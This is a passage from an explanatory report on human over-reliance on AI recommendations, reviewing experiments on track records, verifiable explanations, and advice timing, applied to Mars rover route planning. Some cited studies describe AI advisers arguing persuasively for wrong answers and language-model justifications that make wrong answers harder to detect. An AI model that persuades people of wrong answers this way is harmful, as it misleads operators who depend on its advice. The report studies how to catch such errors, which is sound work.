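NASA has used SHERPA for real decisions. It helped the team choose a landing site from 88 candidates by comparing the missions that each would allow. It also helped them assess whether the rover could manage with two solar panels instead of the three in the design, and they kept all three. Balaban and colleagues report that SHERPA greatly reduced the planners' workload and let them compare plans in a small fraction of the time it would have taken manually. They do not report how often planners caught a bad plan, or whether the robustness measures helped.

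SHERPA's shadow and slope maps come from orbital data, so they could repeat an error in the terrain model the plan depends on. The hazard maps come from the rover's own cameras and give drivers a separate view of the ground once the rover arrives. The team also expects to update the strategic plan with the rover's findings, particularly while it is parked. Until then, planners would need to check the terrain model for mistakes against the original orbital pictures.

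## Showing how the system and the terrain have behaved before

A hazard map describes the ground ahead, and historical data can show how well earlier plans based on such maps turned out. Three kinds of historical data are useful, and each helps the operator answer a different question.

| Historical data | Question it answers | What a rover planner might see |
|---|---|---|
| The system's past accuracy | How often is this system right? | The share of its last 50 routes that were sound |
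| Past cases like the present one | What happened last time in a situation like this? | Two drives over similar slopes, with the recommended route and the result |
| Past measurements of the vehicle or terrain | Do the plan's assumptions match how the rover and the ground behave? | Predicted and measured wheel slip on recent drives |

A planner can use an accuracy figure to decide how carefully to check a system's routes, but not to identify which route is bad. Similar cases and measurements can help the planner find a particular fault.

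### A good record can increase over-reliance

Even an honest accuracy figure can lead people to accept more wrong recommendations. In signal detection theory, the threshold that does the least total harm depends on how often the system is right:

$$c = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{K \times P_{\text{wrong}}}{P_{\text{right}}}\right)$$

Here K is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject a right one. An operator with a d′ of 1.8 who treats both errors as equally bad (K = 1) does best by accepting 29 percent of the wrong recommendations from a system that is right 65 percent of the time, and 63 percent of the wrong ones from a system that is right 90 percent of the time. If accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times worse (K = 10), the figure for the second system drops to 17 percent, and the operator should also reject about a fifth of its right recommendations.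 An interface that displays a good record should therefore also remind operators how much harm a wrong recommendation could do.

Gegoff and colleagues studied the effect of reliability with 193 people, who each completed 120 missions in the uncrewed-vehicle task. The Recommender was right on 65 percent of missions for half the participants and on 90 percent for the other half. Participants never saw these figures. Their instructions described the Recommender as either "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable" but not perfect, and they learned after every mission whether it had been right.

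Both displays in this experiment showed some reasoning. The plainer one gave the Recommender's final score for each vehicle on each capability, and the fuller one also showed how the Recommender calculated it. With the plainer display, people had a lower hit rate when the aid was less reliable. The fuller display removed that difference, so it protected against under-reliance.

People with the fuller display still relied too much on the highly reliable aid. They rejected 65 percent of its wrong plans, compared with 76 percent of the less reliable aid's. People with the plainer display did about as well with the highly reliable aid, rejecting 67 percent. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the reasoning when they expected it to be right, though the experiment did not track where they looked.

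The 11-point drop is weaker evidence than it may seem. It was significant in a planned comparison, but the broader test of whether reliability's effect differed by display was not (p = 0.12). The highly reliable aid also gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, and some of those plans were still right, so each person saw fewer than 12 wrong plans. At a 65 percent rejection rate, each person would accept about four wrong plans or fewer in 120 missions. Mission planners might reasonably prefer that to a less reliable system whose errors people catch more often.

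The instructions and the aid's real performance changed together, so the experiment cannot show what a displayed record would do on its own.

### Learning from experience requires the right answers

People can also build their own record of how a system behaves by using it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reasoning questions. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. Some advisers were always right, some were always wrong, and some were right half the time.

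When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right adviser 67 percent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 percent. When they did not see the correct answers, the wrong adviser persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the right one 38 percent. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

A separate group of students got 47 percent of these questions right, about the same as guessing, so participants had little chance of spotting a bad adviser unaided. A rover driver knows much more about driving, but may not know enough to notice a small, repeated error in the system's slip estimates.

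Operators may miss an AI system's errors even when they can see the outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly labelled some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Physicians could see that patients recovered at the same rate whatever their label, yet they gave the treatment more often to the "sensitive" patients and judged it more effective for them. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the treatment helped nobody. The physicians saw the cases one by one. A table of recoveries by label might have made the error easier to notice, and an interface can compile this kind of table for the operator.

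The system's record should include every route it proposed, including those the drivers rejected or changed, with their reasons. Suppose a system proposes 100 routes, of which 20 are bad, and drivers catch 18 of the bad ones. The rover drives the other 82, and 80 go well. A display based only on completed drives would report a success rate of 98 percent, although only 80 percent of the proposed routes were good. It would credit the system for the drivers' catches and give the drivers a reason to check less.

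### Warnings about trust and changing confidence

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested messages for participants who trusted a system too much or too little during uncrewed-vehicle missions. The messages told them to take their time and check the displayed information carefully, but did not make their use of advice more accurate. A more transparent display improved accuracy, decision time and workload, and adding the messages did not increase that benefit.

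A likely reason is that the message was a general request for more care and didn't identify anything specific to check. A driver learns less about what to check from "Check carefully" than from "this route crosses ground like the last place the wheels slipped". It would also be harder to decide when to send such a message on a real mission, because nobody would know yet whether the current recommendation is right.

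A confidence level that changes with the situation is more specific than an overall accuracy figure. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) compared the two. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence update continually.

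Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Part of this benefit might not carry over to Mars drives, because a pilot can respond to an aircraft that reacts at once, but a planner can't correct a drive after sending it.

The pilots' display also gave a stronger signal than the confidence ratings that Tatasciore and colleagues tested, which brought no overall benefit.

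A more recent experiment suggests a trade-off between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), when the AI was wrong, people who saw its estimated probability for each case reached the right answer 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.2 percent for people who read an explanation from a language model. When the AI was right, the people who saw probabilities agreed with it less often (75.8 against 84.2 percent), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. If the difference holds up, probabilities would seem the better choice for a mission where accepting wrong advice is the worst error.

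### Similar cases help when they include failures

Engineers and doctors often judge a new problem by remembering a similar one. An interface can help by finding past cases, but how it chooses them matters a lot.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was wrong on two. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw similar images from past cases. Those images always had the diagnosis the AI had predicted.

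| | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Similar images added | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language model's explanation added | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The similar images seem to have made people slightly more likely to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. The gap between the first two rows is small, and the study reports a significant extra loss from wrong advice only for the language model's explanations. But one would expect an effect in this direction, since examples that all match the prediction can only support it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, also describes examples as persuasive even when the prediction is wrong.

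Wrong predictions barely affected the accuracy of the 153 primary care doctors in the study's other experiment, but these doctors had little accuracy to lose. Their task was harder, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time. Medical students deferred to the AI more than the doctors did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

An earlier experiment that chose its cases differently had a more promising result. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people predicted either a person's income bracket or their profession. With each prediction, the AI showed the two most similar past cases, what it had predicted for them and the true answers, so participants could see its past mistakes.

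Participants were right about 71 percent of the time with these examples, compared with about 60 percent when they worked alone and 62.5 percent for the AI. When the AI was wrong, they did about as well as they had without it.

| The AI's record on the two similar cases | Wrong predictions shown | Participant gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 20 |
| Wrong on one | 22 | 5 |
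| Right on both | 33 | 9 |

Part of this gap arose because people's own first answers were more often right for the cases in the top row. But the pattern also holds where their first answer was wrong. They corrected it in 7 of 8 cases when the AI had failed on both examples, and in only 2 of 20 when it had succeeded on both.

Seeing two past failures beside a prediction was also a reliable warning in this experiment, because none of the 130 correct predictions appeared with two failures. A larger archive would surely produce some false alarms. The sample was small, most participants knew machine learning well, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual. Even so, the experiment gives a good reason to choose past cases by how closely they match the current situation, whatever their outcome, and to show what the system recommended and what happened next.

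In 33 of the 78 wrong predictions, both examples showed the AI succeeding, and people seldom caught the mistake. This was the most common situation in the table, and it is the most worrying one for a rover planner. Software that compared drives using orbital images alone could similarly match a sandy corridor with firm ground that looks the same from above, then show the planner two successful drives as reassurance. Matching drives on measurements from the rover's own wheels and cameras would be safer.

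### How Curiosity's early finishes exposed a fault

Records of a vehicle's behaviour can reveal errors that no single plan would expose. Curiosity's activities, for example, took 28 percent less time than predicted on average. The team had set the durations conservatively, according to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*. One early finish would have looked like good luck, but over many activities the predictions tended to be too long.

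Eight hours of planned work would take about 5 hours 45 minutes at that rate. A scheduler using the original estimates might leave out a one-hour observation that would have fitted. A planner who could see the predicted and actual durations side by side would have reason to question the estimates.

The average doesn't show how far to cut the time estimates. Suppose ten activities are each predicted to take 60 minutes, and nine take 40 minutes while one takes 72. The average is 43 minutes, 28 percent below the prediction, yet one activity still overran. If the planner had cut every estimate to 43 minutes, that activity would have overrun by 29. The display should therefore also show the spread, so that the planner can decide how often an overrun is acceptable.

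### When an average no longer applies

A software change can make an accurate record misleading. The Perseverance team expected its onboard scheduler to let scientists set less cautious durations. If, for example, they cut a 60-minute estimate to 45 for an activity that takes 43, a tool that still applied Curiosity's 28 percent correction would predict 32 minutes, and the plan would be too tight.

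Software can also change how much harm an error does. According to Mars Daily's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA's Curiosity Picks Up New Skills*, engineers still pad their time estimates, but Curiosity now goes to sleep if it finishes early. This saves energy, so the same overestimate does less harm than before.

A system's overall record can also mislead operators when the terrain changes. Suppose a route planner has been right on 95 percent of routes over bedrock and 60 percent over sand, and nine-tenths of its past routes crossed bedrock. Its overall record is 91.5 percent, which greatly overstates how likely it is to be right if the next route crosses sand.

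Separate records for each kind of ground would help, but each record would contain fewer routes. If the 60 percent comes from only ten sandy routes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent. Similarly, 30 routes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10 percent, even if the ground and the software have stayed the same. The interface should show the number of cases behind each percentage, along with the terrain and software version they came from.

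## Making the explanation easier to check than the task itself

An operator can use a past record, a hazard map or an account of the system's reasoning to spot a bad plan, but general experiments on AI advice suggest that people often don't make the effort. Many explanations have made advice more convincing without making its mistakes easier to find, and researchers have tried to work out why some are better at helping people find them.

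### Explanations that made advice more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reported the result that much of the later work tried to explain. In the earlier studies they reviewed, people could do better simply by deferring to a more accurate AI, so they chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. Two involved judging whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions.

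Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for LSAT questions it was a short written argument for the answer. Some explanations also included support for the second most likely answer, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low.

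On the beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when the words supporting the answer were also highlighted. On all three tasks, working with the AI helped, but no kind of explanation significantly improved on showing the confidence alone. Highlights that a researcher picked by hand did no better than the software's.

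Although average accuracy was steady, explaining the AI's answer on the beer reviews and LSAT questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the comments the researchers analysed, only 17 people, or 5 percent of those who had seen explanations, mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

The book reviews were an exception, where the explanation raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong. Participants found out after each review whether they had been correct, so Bansal and colleagues suspect that they learned from these obvious mistakes to rely on the AI less.

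### Weighing the effort of a check against its value

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If using the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people have no new reason to check. For example, judging the tone of a beer review is already easy, so highlighting words in it saves little effort. LSAT questions are hard, but a written argument about one also saves little effort because it is hard to follow too.

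A simple formula, which is not from their paper, expresses the idea. A check is worth making when

$$p \times q \times L > C$$

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, q is the chance that the check catches the mistake, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, a check catches 90 percent of its mistakes, and each right answer pays 50 cents. The check is then worth 9 cents. For someone who earns 20 cents a minute, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 27 seconds. If a right answer pays one cent, the limit is about half a second.

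People don't calculate this in their heads, and they may check for other reasons, such as enjoying the puzzle. But the formula shows designers that a better explanation can lower C by making the check quicker, or raise q by making the mistake more obvious.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and an AI that was usually 80 percent accurate suggested one. The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 squares on a side to 50. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path to the suggested exit went through a wall.

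The researchers showed this path in four ways. The table gives the results for the largest mazes.

| Explanation | How a person would find a mistake | Acceptance of wrong exits |
|---|---|---|
| Written directions ("left, up, right...") | Trace every step on the maze and look for a wall | About the same as with no explanation |
| Highlighted path | Follow the line and look for a wall | Lower than with no explanation |
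| Highlighted path that stops at a wall | Notice that the line never reaches the exit | Lower than with no explanation, but not clearly lower than with the full path |
| Highlighted path that turns blue after a wall | Notice the blue | Zero |

The directions and the full highlighted path contained the same information but took different amounts of work to compare with the maze, which strongly supports the idea that effort matters.

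The highlighted path made no clear difference on the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. It also didn't help on the medium mazes, where the researchers had expected it to. It helped substantially on the largest mazes. If the paper's estimates are log odds, as their size suggests, the highlighting cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by a factor of almost six. Someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong exits would then accept about 15 percent.

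The zero in the last row comes from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions. Even if all 45 decisions were independent, the result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 8 percent, which would still be very low.

Another experiment used the largest mazes and varied how much people were paid for each correct answer. The 114 participants accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent, and the highlighted path helped again.

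In the last experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze without an explanation and earning fewer credits for one with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to find how much each person would give up for the explanation. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, so they seem to have recognised which explanation would save them effort.

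These results may not apply to other tasks. In the mazes, a wall crossing always meant that the suggested exit was wrong, whereas in the Western Australia task some of the Recommender's mistakes were harmless. The researchers had first tried a more ordinary task, answering questions about Wikipedia passages with the answer highlighted. They found no large effect, stopped early and switched to mazes. They think the passages were too easy to skim for the highlighting to save much work. That is plausible, but the good evidence for their account still comes from mazes, with little from reading tasks.

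Software that could detect the blue path crossing a wall could simply have rejected it. A real system can seldom locate its own mistakes, so a similar warning would usually have to come from a separate check. Vasconcelos acknowledged in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task itself, and said, "Maybe we need to build some."

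### What it takes to verify an answer

Fok and Weld argue more broadly that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take a very long search to colour a complicated network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection.

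Highlighted text can make checking an answer easier than doing the task, but only for some tasks. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. But highlighted praise from the opening of a film review is not enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible.

Fok and Weld support their claim by sorting 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 tasks, but only when people were shown just the AI's answer and confidence.

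The pattern is striking but may be too neat, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were public. One of the five successes is a trivia quiz study that Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had listed among those in which the AI would have done better without people. The table summarizes the hypothesis well, but the maze experiments are better evidence for it.

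Many decisions do not allow a complete check. Fok and Weld discuss several such cases, and each has a counterpart in route planning:

- A path that crosses a wall shows that the path is bad, but not that the exit is unreachable. Likewise, a route that breaks a slope limit tells the driver to reject that route, but not which one to take.
- A valid path does not show that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld suggest that showing the shortest path to every exit would help, though the person would still have to trust that each really was the shortest. A driver can similarly confirm that a route is within the limits without learning whether a better one exists.
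- Some outcomes depend on things nobody can observe. Two routes that look identical on every map may end differently because the soil under one is looser.

In the last case, counting right and wrong acceptances can be unfair to the operator. If a driver accepts a well-supported route and the rover gets stuck on hidden loose soil, that counts as over-reliance under the usual scoring. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the driver had good reason to expect the system's choice to be better than their own. This is fairer, but it depends on estimates of the driver's and the system's skill, which are hard to make for rare events.

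A partial check can still be worthwhile. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90 percent of the path through a maze would save enough effort to help. In a mission, an explanation that lets a driver quickly rule out one dangerous fault leaves more time to look for other faults.

### Easier to read does not mean easier to check

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that explanations should be short and simple. The paper measures how well language models' justifications help a judge decide whether an answer is correct. Its score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge who accepts every answer gets only 0.5 out of 1.

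Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because the justifications for their wrong answers were harder to recognize as wrong. Rewriting the justifications in simpler language did not reliably raise scores, and on school mathematics problems it lowered them for all three models the researchers tested.

Adding information from outside the original justification worked better. For mathematics, the researchers compared each answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score for all three models. The same method did not reliably help on factual questions, but fact-checks from a stronger model did.

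The judges in these tests were other language models, so the gains may not carry over fully to people. In a small comparison, 19 students judging answers to competition mathematics problems were right 84 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 81 percent when they also saw the justification. The difference, about four judgements out of some 150, is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

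### Easy and hard decisions in the Munich experiment

A Munich experiment seems at first to contradict the maze results. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as physician or surgeon. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights of the words that had counted for and against it. The AI was right 74 percent of the time, and each participant saw five wrong suggestions.

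The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they answered without the AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty of a biography is

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The biographies that the AI got wrong had scores from 0.10, where 92 percent of people agreed, to 0.66, where 47 percent did.

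People accepted far more wrong suggestions as the biographies got harder. On the easiest biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the highlights seemed to increase over-reliance slightly.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. Overall, the effect of the highlights changed with difficulty by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.039), but when the researchers split the biographies into easy, medium and hard, they found no significant effect within any group. The change was also not significant in how often people chose the correct profession (p = 0.118). Only 14 biographies had wrong suggestions, so one or two unusual ones could have affected the pattern. The safest reading is that the highlights stopped helping on hard decisions.

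In the maze experiments, explanations helped on the hardest task, whereas in the Munich biography experiment they helped on the easiest. Zhang and colleagues point out that the tasks were difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of searching, but it has one answer that anyone can recognise. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one, but it fits more than one profession, and more effort may not show which is right.

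The explanations also differed in how well they let a person check the answer. When the explanation is a path through a maze, a person can check the answer by following it. Highlighted words show what influenced the AI, but seeing that it gave weight to the word "patients" does little to help someone who cannot tell whether a biography describes a physician or a surgeon.

These differences explain most of the apparent conflict, but not why the highlights helped on easy biographies. People could have answered those correctly without help, so the cost-benefit account predicts little effect, and Zhang and colleagues had expected none. Perhaps the highlights exposed foolish reasons for the AI's more obvious mistakes. That would fit the book-review task in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where explanations helped people reject AI mistakes that most of them would not have made alone.

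Checking a planned route can be difficult because the work is laborious or because the evidence is ambiguous. Measuring the slope along a long route is laborious, but the result is clear, so a good display can save the operator much of the work. An orbital image may not show clearly, even to an expert, whether a dark patch is firm or loose. A closer picture might resolve that, but highlighting the pixels that influenced the AI probably would not.

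### Higher stakes

The cost-benefit account also predicts that people will check more when mistakes have worse consequences. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment by Loft and colleagues, higher stakes led participants to use the calculator more and reject more wrong advice, but also to report a heavier workload. They took longer over high-risk decisions with the less transparent display, but not with the more transparent one.

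A later experiment did not find the same benefit. In the first study in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 students did a similar task with similar bonuses and could ask to see more of the Recommender's working. They asked for it on 40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones, a difference that was not significant. Higher stakes also did not help them reject more wrong advice.

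One possible reason is that a calculator let participants work out the answer themselves, while the extra detail in the later experiment came from the Recommender and might have been wrong. Greater motivation may help only when people have a check they consider worth making. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so this is a guess.

Rover drivers already know that a mistake could end a mission, so raising the stakes is not a realistic way to improve their decisions. People can also be short of time even when the stakes are high. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who were too busy to examine explanations for individual patients and asked for proof that the tool had passed clinical validation. Making explanations quicker to check would probably help operators under similar pressure more than reminding them to be careful.

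### A paragraph of reasons or a marked map

Suppose a rover must not drive on slopes steeper than 20 degrees. A system proposes a new route made of twelve ten-metre segments. Its explanation is a paragraph stating that the route avoids a patch of sand, saves 15 metres and stays within the slope limit. In fact, the seventh segment crosses a slope of 23 degrees.

To find the mistake from the paragraph, the driver has to compare every segment with a slope map, which takes six minutes at half a minute each. A lunar flight controller might have only five minutes for the whole review. A map could instead colour the seventh segment red and label it "23°, limit 20°", so the driver could go straight to that spot and look at the pictures of it. This is similar to the difference between written directions and a highlighted wall crossing, but none of these experiments tested such a map with rover drivers.

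The red mark, like the blue path, would have to come from a separate check. If the fault is in the planner's terrain data, that check needs different data, such as heights measured with the rover's own cameras.

An unmarked segment can be just as misleading as a wrong sentence, because a driver may take it as proof of safety when nobody has checked it. The map could avoid this by using four marks:

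| Mark on the segment | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Red | The separate check puts the slope above the limit |
| Amber | The slope is below the limit, but by less than the possible measurement error |
| Crosshatching | The separate check has no data here |
| Green | The slope is below the limit by more than the possible error |

Even then, green would mean only that the slope is acceptable. The ground could still be loose sand, so the label should read "slope checked", not "safe". Attractive graphics can make this problem worse. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs (diagrams of linked facts) overtrusted wrong AI answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations.

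Drivers will also learn to ignore red marks if most of them flag harmless stretches, such as a few centimetres of slightly steeper ground that a rover might safely cross. The label should therefore give the length of the steep stretch as well as its angle.

A map of slopes should come with one sentence naming the outcrop the route is meant to reach, because a driver can't tell from the map that a goal is missing. A driver who knows where the scientists want to go can check that sentence in a moment.

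## Choosing when the explanation appears

A slope map that takes a minute to check does little good if the driver opens it after deciding to accept the route. An interface can show the explanation every time, only on request, or only when a mistake seems likely. It can also hold back the recommendation until the operator has made a first judgement, or show the analysis with no recommendation.

### Always visible or on request

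Explanations that are always visible have the best-documented results. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* pools six experiments with the uncrewed-vehicle task, each comparing a basic display with a fuller one. On average, the fuller display again sped up decisions and helped people keep good plans, but did not reliably help them reject wrong ones.

Two of those experiments also tested whether people would use the detail better if they had to ask for it. In one, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and chose a display before the recommendation appeared. In the other, 88 students started with the basic display and could click for more at any time. The Recommender was right on 80 percent of missions.

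Students asked for more detail on about 41 percent of missions. The detail appeared at once and did not clutter the screen, yet 33 of the 161 students never requested it. In the first experiment, students asked more often on missions they found hard. The missions on which they asked had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the rest.

Having the choice did not make students more accurate than either fixed display. In the first experiment, their hit rate was 0.91 with the choice, 0.92 with the fuller display and 0.88 with the basic one, and correct rejections did not differ significantly. The choice may have had little benefit because the fuller display itself did not significantly improve overall sensitivity in either experiment. The researchers could not tell whether asking for detail helped on a given mission, since students mostly asked on the harder ones.

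An explanation shown only on request does not help operators catch a bad plan that looks easy, though asking for more detail is sensible when a mission looks hard. A driver who saw nothing wrong with the route through Perseverance's sand corridor would have had no reason to click for an explanation. The default view should therefore include a warning about missing images, while the full calculation can appear on request.

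### Asking for advice and asking for detail

An operator who requests an explanation may be unsure what to do or may doubt the system. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in online experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time.

In the first experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer, and did so for 27 percent of the pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the answer appeared immediately. They agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its answer, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

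In the second experiment, 77 people could always see the AI's answer and could ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. They asked for it on 13 percent of the pairs, and then agreed with the AI less often. Kokje and colleagues think people asked when they already doubted the answer. The score did not improve overall accuracy, perhaps because it was a single number with no reasons attached.

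These doubts had some basis. People asked for the score on 20 percent of the pairs the AI got wrong and 12 percent of those it got right. After a request, the chance that the AI was wrong was therefore

$$\frac{0.075 \times 0.199}{0.126} \approx 0.12$$

This is higher than the usual 7.5 percent but far too low to justify rejecting the answer. A mission interface could still record which parts of a plan prompted requests and point a second reviewer to them.

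### A first judgement before the advice

An operator who sees a recommendation first may judge everything else in relation to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to prevent this with methods adapted from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses encourage clinicians to think through a diagnosis.

Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour. Some people saw this at once, while others used one of three designs meant to make them think:

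- They had to click to see the suggestion.
- They made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds, supposedly while the AI processed the picture.

Together, these designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. As Kokje and colleagues point out, the results combine the on-request design with the others, so it is hard to say how much each design contributed.

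People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A mission team that chose its interface by asking operators which version they liked could therefore pick one that does less to reduce over-reliance. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

### When the operator and the system share a mistake

If the operator judges first, the interface can show advice only when the system disagrees. This saves time, but the operator gets no warning when both make the same mistake. The third face-matching experiment, with 86 participants, shows how much that can matter. Participants judged some pairs with the AI's answer visible from the start. For others, they answered alone first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their own.

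The table converts the published percentages into errors per 1,000 pairs, of which the AI judged 925 correctly and 75 incorrectly.

| | AI's answer shown at once | Shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer differs from a right AI answer | 56 | 40 |
| Final answer matches a wrong AI answer | 21 | 28 |
| **Total errors** | **77** | **68** |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, but the differences within each kind of case were. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In this experiment, however, people's final answers moved in the opposite direction. The paper's figure for over-reliance falls because it counts only advice that people saw. In 19 of the 28 cases in the table, the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared. In the other nine, the person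 was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

Each person saw only about three wrong AI answers per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain. The risk would be greater on a mission if the driver and the route planner worked from the same orbital images, because they would probably miss the same sand. The interface should therefore show the independent evidence even when the driver and planner agree.

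Drawing a complete route first would also use up much of the time the AI saves. A smaller first judgement, such as marking the ground to avoid on the rover's own images, could be enough. At the sand corridor, a driver might have marked the ripples before seeing Claude's route, and software could then have highlighted where the route came too close to them. These experiments did not test a first judgement of that kind.

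### Explanations that depend on the operator's trust

An interface can also add an explanation only when the operator seems likely to misuse the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with members of the public, who answered science questions, and doctors, who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone before seeing the AI's answer and confidence. They then gave a final answer, learned the correct one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

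The doctors' trust rating helped predict whether they would accept the AI's diagnosis. When a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors with high trust accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when their trust was higher.

The researchers tried to counter both tendencies. If trust was below 5, the person saw a short argument for the AI's answer. If it was above 8, they saw one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. The researchers measured success by adding the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted to the share of its right answers that people rejected, counting only cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI.

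Supporting arguments reduced this total by 9 to 38 percent when trust was low, depending on the task and the AI's calibration. Opposing arguments reduced it by 19 to 36 percent when trust was high. Showing the same arguments every time generally worked less well, and always showing supporting arguments made the doctors less accurate.

Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Anyone who saw a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the recommendation, with no added argument, reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown before the recommendation when trust was low, did not help.

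A mission would rarely have the information this method needs. In the study, participants reported their trust after every problem and learned at once whether the AI had been right. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from people's past interactions, but their best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the reported ratings. All the estimation methods were poor at identifying moments of very high or low trust.

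Low trust can also be justified. If a driver doubts a planner because it keeps misjudging sand, a persuasive argument for its next sandy route could do harm. It would be safer to let the route determine when the extra explanation appears. For example, the interface could show reasons for doubt whenever the route enters ground without close-up images. The software would not have to guess what the driver is feeling, but this rule still needs testing.

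### Analysis without a recommendation

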